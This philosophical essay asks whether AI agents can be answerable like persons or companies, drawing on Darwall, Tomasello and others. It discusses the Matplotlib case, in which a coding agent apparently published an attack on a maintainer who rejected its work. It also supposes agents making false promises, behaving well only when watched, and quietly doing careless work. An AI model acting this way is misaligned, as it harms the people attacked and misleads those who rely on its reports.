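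People already blame something that has no body. In 2017 United Airlines had a passenger, David Dao, forcibly removed from a plane, which left him seriously injured, and the airline at first blamed him. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, note that this attempt to deny responsibility provoked particularly strong outrage. They use Darwall's account to work out when anger at a company, as opposed to anger at its staff, is appropriate. A company must meet three conditions:

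- Attitude: people can form reactive attitudes towards the company itself.
- Address: by expressing those attitudes to the company, people can start a dialogue with it.
- Authority: the company can treat other people as sources of moral reasons, look at its own conduct as they would, and respond by explaining itself or by making amends and changing.

They do not claim that any actual company meets these conditions, only that this is what it would take.

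The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. You can address a person by speaking to her, but addressing a company requires what Morrison and colleagues also call a forum, such as a complaints form, a newspaper or a court. Everyone with a complaint, or someone representing them, must have access to a forum, and the company must pass on what it hears there to its decision-makers. If a company hires somebody to read its Twitter mentions but does nothing with what he reads, people on Twitter are only talking about the company.

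Anyone can type a complaint into a chat window and get an immediate answer, but that may not be enough to hold the system accountable. Suppose the refund agent has no memory of earlier conversations. It apologises to the customer on Monday, and on Tuesday it makes the same false promise to somebody else. The first customer's complaint has not reached anything that decides how the shop treats its customers. By the standard that Morrison and colleagues set for companies, she has not yet addressed the agent, even if it replied politely.

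Under the third condition, an agent can be intelligent without being competent. Morrison and colleagues imagine a charity, ImpactCo, which runs schools and discovers that a member of staff has abused some of the children. It weighs justice for the children against the donations it would lose, decides that nobody is likely to find out, and covers up the crime. ImpactCo can reason and revise its plans, but the victims matter to it only as a danger to its work. An AI system that considered complaints only for their effect on its goals would have the same defect, however accurately it calculated that effect.

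Companies also have a lasting identity, which a language model may lack. United has a name, procedures and a culture that survive when staff leave, so people can be angry at the company itself. A single language model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and the owner of the Matplotlib agent told Shambaugh that he or she had switched it between models from several providers. It is hard to say who is apologising if one model wrote the attack and another the apology. One could reasonably reply that the agent is the account and its files, and that models come and go like employees. But then the files have to make the agent's conduct depend on its past commitments, as a company's procedures and culture do.

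Companies also own things, so they can pay compensation and be worse off for it. This would be the easiest difference between companies and AI agents to remove, since agents can already set up cryptocurrency wallets. But taking money from a wallet would penalize the agent only if it had some use for the money. Otherwise, the penalty would fall on whoever funded the wallet.

The members of a company are harder to replace in an artificial system. Morrison and colleagues suggest that a company can look at itself from a victim's point of view because its members can do so and its procedures combine their judgements. The company need not feel guilty, provided it can conclude that guilt would be appropriate. A diverse board may do this better than one person, because its members correct one another's biases. Such a company contains dozens of moral agents, some of whom may feel guilty about what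 happened to the passenger.

Companies can answer to others without having a body, but they are made up of people who already have that competence. An artificial system would need to have it itself, so companies are a weaker precedent for machines. They are a better model for the shop and its artificial refund agent together, because the customer can hold the shop responsible for what the refund agent promised even if the refund agent is not a moral agent.

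### Resentment towards something that may feel nothing

People can be angry at machines and can sympathise with them, but this does not show that those feelings are appropriate. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. People also curse hurricanes, and Morrison and colleagues point out that this anger is not a reactive attitude, because nobody can have a dialogue with a hurricane.

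Two philosophers who write about companies think that blame fails when its target cannot feel. Amy Sepinwall argues that blame is meant to make the wrongdoer feel guilty, and that the discomfort makes him change. David Shoemaker argues that angry blame demands remorse, the pain of seeing what you did from the victim's side, and that only remorse allows the victim to let her anger go. He thinks a company could have something that works like guilt, but that nothing could work like remorse without being felt. Both arguments apply at least as strongly to a machine as to a company.

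Morrison and colleagues reply to Sepinwall that blame may be useful because it hurts, but that usefulness need not be the reason for blaming. Strawson had already distinguished between blaming someone and trying to improve him. They reply to Shoemaker that a victim cannot see into a human wrongdoer's mind either. She relies on credible signs of sincerity, such as making amends and behaving differently, and a company can give those too.

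The second reply works less well for machines than for people. When a man weeps over what he did, his victim has good reason to think he is in pain, because she is built like him and knows what her own tears mean. She has no such reason when a machine has learnt to write about tears, though she can still check whether it makes amends. So the victim of a machine can know that it is remorseful only if remorse requires a change in what the wrongdoer does, and not pain.

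Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, makes the most thorough case that moral agency does not require consciousness, meaning the subjective feel of experience, such as what pain is like. Semler takes moral agency to require four abilities: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding those reasons. Semler argues that a being could have each of these without feeling anything. For instance, a woman can want a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, without the wanting feeling like anything.

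It is harder to show that an artificial system could grasp moral concepts. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares a being without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that detects the colour of whatever she touches. She can call a tomato red, but Rodogno thinks she misses part of the concept because she cannot grasp how colours affect people's moods. Semler answers that she can learn that blue calms people and even why it does, and that nobody grasps any concept completely. A being knows enough to see what it must not do if it knows that pain makes people desperate to escape it and that causing pain is wrong.

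Carissa Véliz thinks that a moral agent needs some experience of pleasure and pain, though not of every kind. Semler doubts that such limited experience is what gives people moral understanding, because someone who has only been a bit sad doesn't thereby understand depression, and people can see that an octopus's suffering matters without knowing what it is like. But all of Semler's examples concern people who have felt something. Semler concedes that nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that something could is partly speculative.

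Semler's last example is a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that works exactly as a human does but feels nothing. It injures somebody, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers compensation. Semler sees no reason to excuse it. The example is persuasive about the zombie, but it depends on the stipulation that the zombie works as we do in every other respect. It gives us reason to think that feeling might not be needed for accountability, but very little help in judging whether a particular machine has the abilities that are needed.

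Some psychopaths seem able to understand moral reasons without caring about them. Morrison and colleagues argue that they are not moral agents because they do not acknowledge anyone's authority, while Semler suggests that they may simply be bad moral agents. A machine that wrote excellent essays on honesty but lied whenever it benefited from lying would raise the same question of whether it was a bad moral agent or not a moral agent at all. Adding a feeling of pain would not obviously help in either case unless the pain was about the right thing.

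Semler seems to me to have the better argument about obligations. Answerability on Darwall's account depends on the wrongdoer judging himself and acting on the judgement. Feeling matters more to whether the machine can be wronged. Semler leaves open the possibility that consciousness is necessary for being a moral patient. If it is, there could be moral agents that nobody can wrong, whereas a six-month-old infant can be wronged but is not yet a moral agent.

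None of this means that existing systems qualify. In a January 2025 doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler argues that they lack the beliefs and desires that intentional action requires and have only a minimal grasp of moral reasons. AI agents have become far more capable since then, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, considering these newer agents in July 2026, likewise conclude that existing systems do not qualify as persons.

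### Whether a machine's words are its own

A system might understand a promise without being the one who made it. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) focuses on this condition of ownership. A woman who makes a promise takes it as hers, so she can later see that she has kept or broken it. A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is and then picks one, partly at random. Keshet argues that this randomness is not choice and that nobody inside the process endorses the result. A model may write that people ought to keep promises and, in another conversation, justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding.

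Part of this argument depends on a dated picture of how models learn. Keshet describes training as predicting the next word of human texts, and says that the model's own sampled output plays no part in it. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens the tendencies that led to the better ones. Reinforcement learning does not give a model commitments, just as training a dog with rewards does not give the dog commitments. But because models also learn from their own output, Keshet cannot infer what they lack from the claim that they only reproduce statistical patterns in what people wrote.

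The description of the mechanism also cannot settle the question by itself, because one could describe a woman's promise as the firing of neurons, some of it random, and find no endorsement there either. Keshet answers that the woman's thoughts mean something to her, whereas a thermometer's reading means something only to the people who look at it, and that language models are like the thermometer. Keshet's argument then depends on whether this is true, and philosophers who think that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system will not accept it.

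The example about promises is more useful because we can test it. People contradict themselves too, but you can remind someone of a promise the next day, and they have to keep it, explain themselves or admit that they have broken it. If a system could detect the conflict between its two statements, withdraw one and abide by the other in later conversations, it would do much of what Keshet says it cannot.

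Fenoglio (2026) would reject such a test. Drawing on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, *Asymmetric Communication* argues that committing yourself depends on your position among people who can challenge you, sanction you and stop taking your word. No behaviour can show that a machine occupies this position, though a cleverer model makes it easier to think that it does. The relevant condition is liability to sanction, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could make machines meet it.

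If being answerable depends partly on how people treat you, then the fact that nobody now holds machines to account does not show that nobody could. But holding machines to account would not by itself make them accountable. Medieval courts put animals on trial, and this did not help the animals understand the charges.

The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä raise a different doubt about ownership, arguing that an artificial agent cannot be responsible because somebody designed it, which makes it like a person whom someone else is manipulating. The hypnotised husband in Rowlands's example, who deserves no credit for mopping the floor, is such a person. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, replies that designed agents can be responsible on all the mainstream theories of responsibility.

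In an earlier work, *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) holds that a moral agent must both respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, and that artificial systems normally cannot do both. If the designers supply the moral answers, the system merely defers to them. Gudmunsen proposes letting artificial agents evolve, as human moral abilities did, instead of writing the answers in.

The comparison with manipulation is weaker than it looks, because parents also shape their children's values without asking them. The difference seems to be that a child can later question what she was taught, whereas the husband cannot question his longing to mop. By that standard, a designed system's conduct would be its own to the extent that it could assess and revise the values it started with. The soul file in the Matplotlib case permitted revision, and Shambaugh thinks this may be how a coding assistant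 came to treat a rejection as an attack on its identity. The ability to change values is therefore clearly not enough unless the changes are made for good reasons.

### Letting the makers off

Some critics are concerned mainly with what happens when people call a machine an agent. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, which discusses the Matplotlib case, the doctor and bioethicist Adam Schiavi warns of "responsibility laundering", in which people say that the bot did it. Schiavi holds that an AI agent can simulate regret but cannot bear a sanction, repair the damage or ask forgiveness. The condition at issue is again liability to sanction. Schiavi proposes that a publicly named person authorise what each agent may do, be able to stop it at any time, and remain answerable even if it exceeds its limits.

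*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes a similar danger in public offices. It uses the term "ethics sink" for a gap in responsibility that people hide by mistaking a system for a moral agent. For example, a woman who loses her benefits might be told that the system decided, and stop looking for the official who chose to use it. The paper argues that only humans should count as moral agents, because the point of holding anyone accountable is to maintain or improve society.

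The danger is real, and it gives people reason to be careful in what they say about machines, but it is not evidence of what machines can do. It also arises only if blaming one party excuses another. When a shop assistant cheats a customer, a manager who trained him badly and ignored earlier complaints is also to blame. The owner of the Matplotlib agent left it running for six days after the attack on Shambaugh, and is answerable for that whether or not the agent was answerable for anything.

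People can correct a machine without regarding it as a moral agent. Morrison and colleagues compare punishing companies to training a dog, since courts can fine a company simply to change its behaviour. So a company cannot escape a fine by making itself incapable of moral agency, and its officers cannot escape by blaming the company. Likewise, a developer can retrain or switch off an AI agent without resenting it, while the people it harmed direct their resentment at the owner.

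### What a fluent apology is worth

The post in which the Matplotlib agent admitted crossing a line has several possible explanations. The agent's owner may have written it or asked for it. 404 Media found a great deal of human activity posing as AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The model may instead have produced what people typically write after they have gone too far, since it was trained on many examples. Or the agent may have accepted that Shambaugh had been right to object.

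An artificial system that learnt to apologise from people might still be competent to be held accountable, since children learn it from people too. But its apology is weak evidence of that competence, because we would expect much the same words from a system that had only learnt the form. In a person, an apology normally comes with signs such as embarrassment, an effort to repair the damage and more care next time. A language model can produce the words without any of these.

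Varying the complaint would give better evidence. Suppose the refund agent deals with two equally furious customers, one whose money never came and one whose money came on time. A system that has learnt only to placate people will apologise to both, whereas one that recognises legitimate demands should apologise to the first and politely show the second her bank record, even if the second has far more public influence. The researchers would then check whether the agent made up the first customer's loss when doing so set back its own target, and whether it stopped making the same promise to later customers who had never complained.

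Developers could train a system to pass this test, so the researchers would need failures that nobody had prepared it for. They would also have to look for signs that the system knew it was being tested, since behaving well only under observation would show mere caution. If it still distinguished just complaints from unjust ones, made amends even when this set back its own goals, and kept its word weeks later, the charge that it had only learnt how people apologise would be much less convincing. Sepinwall and Shoemaker could still doubt that it felt anything.

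## Whether an artificial system could share a goal or a commitment

An AI agent that kept its promises to a shop's customers would still only be serving them. Tomasello thinks that people became answerable to one another as partners, who pursued a goal together and objected when one let the other down. For machines to become answerable in the same way, they would first have to share goals with somebody, which requires being able to have goals. Tomasello has a theory, developed for animals, of what having a goal requires.

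### Lizards, squirrels, apes and people

A thermostat has a target temperature, measures the room, and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. Tomasello bases his theory in *The Evolution of Agency* on this process, which engineers call feedback control. Evolution cannot prepare an animal for everything it might meet, so some animals have evolved to pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the circumstances, and check whether what they are doing works. Tomasello calls these animals agents. A thermostat is not an agent by this definition because it has nothing to decide.

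Tomasello distinguishes four types of agency among the ancestors of humans. The first is goal-directed agency in early vertebrates, for which he uses lizards as a model. According to emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, a blog post about his 2022 book, a lizard's goals, such as eating and avoiding predators, are hard-wired, but it has to pick out a particular cricket, chase it, and try again if it misses. It considers one action at a time and either goes ahead or doesn't.

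Early mammals had intentional agency. A squirrel that spots a nut on a lower branch looks from the nut to the trunk and back before it either jumps or runs down the trunk. Tomasello infers that it compares the two plans, and he credits it with an "executive tier", a level of control that lets it imagine possible actions and their results, choose one, and stop if the action goes wrong.

Great apes also monitor how they make decisions, which Tomasello calls rational agency. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello 2022) describes an experiment in which apes chose between two opaque tubes, one of which held food. If they had seen the food go in, they chose almost at once, and if not, they first bent down to look inside. In a later experiment, apes that had heard the food rattle in a tube did not look, and apes that looked into an empty tube chose the other without checking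 it. This suggests that they were not just following a rule to search whenever they hadn't seen the food. Tomasello concludes that apes can tell when they are uncertain and that their uncertainty comes from missing information. Other researchers think that apes only notice a feeling of uncertainty.

Humans added shared agency. In *Evolutionary foundations of social identity*, Li, Grueneisen and Tomasello (2026) explain that an ape regulates its own behaviour, whereas partners with a joint goal regulate each other's. When the chaser in the antelope hunt protests that the spearer has gone looking for honey, she is correcting an error in what the two of them are doing. Tomasello calls this a "socially constituted feedback control system" in a passage from his 2022 book that Kling quotes in *Cooperation Requires Large Brains*. Li and colleagues date the beginnings of shared agency to about two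 million years ago, whereas Tomasello had dated human dependence on joint hunting to 400,000 years ago.

### Agents that began with language

Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that people who want to make AI more human-like could learn from how human agency evolved. The animal ancestors of humans organised their actions in a series of qualitatively distinct ways, each more complex than the one before. Humans then formed shared agencies, which they coordinate through language.

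AI agents came about in nearly the opposite order, since developers first train a language model to predict text and only then equip it to act. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this with brains, which evolved to control behaviour and make predictions because predictions improve that control.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a website's payment page. A program around the model, called the runtime, sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model writes some reasoning and an instruction, such as to open a file or run a test. The runtime carries out the instruction and adds the result to the text the model reads next. If the test fails, the model reads the error message and tries something else, and the cycle continues until it reaches a stopping condition.

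Agents of this kind now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They pursue a goal, check the result and correct themselves, so they seem to have goal-directed agency at least as clearly as a lizard does. They can also write down two possible repairs, compare them and abandon one that fails, so they seem to match the squirrel too. Tomasello infers an animal's executive tier from its behaviour, so he could hardly require more evidence for these two steps.

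Some critics would deny even this much. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reports their view that systems built on language models have no goals apart from their prompts and may only mimic agency. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, agree that people mostly set the end goals, as when a passenger gives a driverless taxi a destination, and that the system forms only sub-goals and plans. But the lizard did not choose its goals either. Its goals persist because it will get hungry again, whereas the AI agent does nothing until somebody gives it a task.

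Chai and Railton treat agency as a set of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. On this view, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room is an agent, but has these capacities only to a low degree. Rating each capacity separately suits AI agents better than a single ranking does, because they can plan far better than a squirrel and still depend on people for their goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) found that when language models do choose goals, they don't choose as people do.

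Other critics tie agency to life. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* objects that Tomasello leaves out the living organism that every psychological agent presupposes. *Cognition spaces* (2026) rates artificial systems high in computational complexity but low in agency, and holds that biological agency is inseparable from an organism's self-maintenance. If this is a definition, nothing a machine did could count against it. The objection is more interesting when the machine is supposed to be someone's partner, because a partner normally has something to lose.

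Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that we should think of large models as a technology that lets people use information others have accumulated, not primarily as agents. This describes a language model better than it describes the agents that developers build around one. Unlike a library, such an agent can keep working towards a goal, for example by fixing and retesting a website's payment page until it works.

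### Rational agency and the runtime

It is less clear whether AI agents have what Tomasello calls rational agency. An agent that opens a settings file instead of guessing what it contains seems to do what the apes did when they looked into the tubes. But it may only be following a habit of the programmers whose work it learnt from. Researchers could adapt the rattling-food experiment by letting the agent learn the setting from an unexpected source, such as a remark in an unrelated error message. An agent that kept track of what it didn't know should then not open the file. It should also check more carefully when a mistake would be more serious, as apes do when the reward is larger.

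The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than its behaviour. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that this reasoning may be a plausible story that does not reflect how the model reached its decision. The paper adds that a model trained on records of what people did can write fluently about a plan and still misjudge whether it will work. Training the model on the results of its own actions reduces this problem.

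In many agents, part of the executive tier lies outside the model. The runtime sets which tools are available, how often to retry, when to stop and what to remember. The same model can be reliable with one runtime and erratic with another, even if the two runtimes differ only in how they format its instructions. A symposium held by the Montreal research consortium IVADO (2026) asked whether suitable behaviour is enough to make an artificial system an agent, or whether one has to know its internal states.

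An artificial system's behaviour is probably enough to show that it is a goal-directed agent, provided we count the model and the runtime together as the agent. Behaviour is less reliable evidence of commitment. Tomasello treats persistence as a sign of it, but if a runtime setting makes the model try fifty times before giving up, its persistence is evidence about the person who chose that number, not about the model's commitment.

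### What a machine partner would have to do

Suppose a woman and an AI agent agree to produce a conference programme by Friday. She will write to the speakers, and it will draw up the timetable. She types "Shall we?" and it replies "Sure", which would be enough for a joint commitment between two people. But the exchange creates a joint commitment only if the two really share the goal and both know that they do.

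An agent whose only goal was a finished timetable would treat the woman's letters as one more source of data. In children, one sign of a joint goal is that they help a partner more than they help a child they have not been working with. This test is hard to apply to an assistant trained to help whoever asks, because it would help the woman whether or not they shared a goal. Researchers would have to limit its time so that it could help either her or an equally needy stranger, and see whether its agreement with her made it more likely to choose her.

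Knowing that they share the goal requires memory. The runtime determines how much of Monday's conversation the model receives on Thursday, so the woman may remember an agreement that is missing from the model's input. People forget promises too, but they often recognise them when reminded. The model would have to rely on her account unless the runtime had kept a record.

She can already object to the agent's failures, and a good agent will then correct the timetable. It is harder to say what it would take for the agent to object to her failures. A calendar reminder that the letters are late isn't an objection. Three-year-olds protest less if a partner excused themselves before leaving or never understood the task. An agent that objected as these children do would press the woman if she went quiet without explanation, release her from the commitment if she wrote that her father was ill, and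 not object to a colleague who had never agreed to help.

Even then she might ask why she should be accountable to the agent. For Tomasello, breaking a commitment is a moral matter because it harms someone who was relying on you. His hunters went hungry together, which won't happen to the agent. If nothing can go badly for the agent, a late programme harms the speakers and perhaps the agent's owner, but not the agent itself. The critics who connect agency with self-maintenance have a stronger case here than they did about goals.

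Gilbert's account requires less, because on her view an open show of readiness entitles each partner to object, whether or not anyone is harmed. A machine with nothing to lose could have standing to object, provided that its "Sure" expressed a readiness of its own and was not just a likely reply. But the obligation need not be moral, so a machine could be a partner in Gilbert's sense without being a moral agent.

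Partners also have to let each other know when they mean to stop, as most three-year-olds do when they leave a game they have agreed to play. An AI agent that came to doubt that the conference was a good idea could instead carry on and produce a careless timetable without saying so. An open refusal would let the woman argue with it or find someone else to do the job. When a partner hides that he has stopped trying, the other has no chance to object, and the two cannot correct each other.

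### Feeling bound to a machine

People might feel committed to a machine even if it cannot be committed to them. Strasser (2024), in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, argues that philosophers' accounts of joint action fit only sophisticated adults, and so don't describe well an adult playing with a small child or working with a language model. She proposes that joint action can be asymmetric, with partners who have different abilities. She also adopts the "minimal sense of commitment" from John Michael and colleagues. Ordinary commitment combines expectations about a partner with the motivation to act on them, but on this view either can occur alone, and in the most minimal case only the human has any sense of commitment.

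This may well describe how it feels to work with a machine, but it does not describe a joint commitment in Tomasello's sense, because the machine could not object if the person left or release her from the agreement. Attachment is not a joint commitment either. Strasser mentions users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who felt in 2023 that an update had taken away their best friend. But people also grieve for houses they have had to leave, without thinking that they owed the houses anything.

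Researchers could distinguish commitment from attachment using the method they use with children. Some adults would agree with a robot to finish a task together, while others would do the same task beside the robot without an agreement. All would then get a better offer elsewhere. If the agreement made people feel bound, those who had agreed should turn down the offer more often. Saying goodbye before leaving would be weaker evidence, since some people are polite to chatbots out of habit. A third group with a human partner would show how much of the feeling depends on the partner being a person.

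Wording may also affect whether people feel committed. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Vasil and Tomasello in which three-year-olds were more likely to acknowledge to a partner that they were leaving if the activity had been introduced as something "we" were doing, rather than something "you" and "I" were doing side by side. A chatbot that regularly writes "we" might make adults feel similarly bound, even if it had no claim on them.

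### Would it have to evolve?

Tomasello explains how one line of apes came to share goals, but his account does not rule out other ways of developing that ability. His theory already allows a similar ability to evolve more than once. In a passage of his 2022 book quoted by emptywheel, he writes that crows and parrots have "almost certainly" evolved executive control similar to that of mammals, presumably in parallel.

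Humans also develop shared agency partly through learning. Li and colleagues deny that shared agency with a cultural group emerges directly from genes. The form it takes in a child depends on what her culture offers and what she learns from it. A language model learns from the same culture's records. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* attributes much of such models' competence to the solutions and corrections already in human texts, which would be hard to discover by trial and error. These texts presumably contain many quarrels and apologies too. But a child also learns from people who are annoyed with her in particular and whose company she wants to keep.

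Engineers could instead try to recreate the conditions that Tomasello thinks early humans faced. *No agent is an island* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that natural intelligence emerged in networks of interacting agents, and notes that certain population structures have enabled artificial agents to master games such as Capture the Flag. Winning a team game is not enough to show a shared goal, since Tomasello thinks that chimpanzees catch monkeys together without one. A better experiment would make artificial agents depend on one another for rewards, let them choose their partners and give them a signal they could use to complain. The agents would have to start without human text, because otherwise they might just copy human complaints.

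If these agents merely dropped bad partners, Tomasello's conditions would have produced only partner choice. His account would gain support if they began to complain about broken agreements but not about accidents, and if the offenders then behaved better even when the complainer could neither leave nor punish them. A language model that passed the same tests without having depended on a partner would suggest that those conditions aren't necessary. Both results are possible, because the same ability can arise in more than one way, as executive control seems to have done in crows and squirrels.
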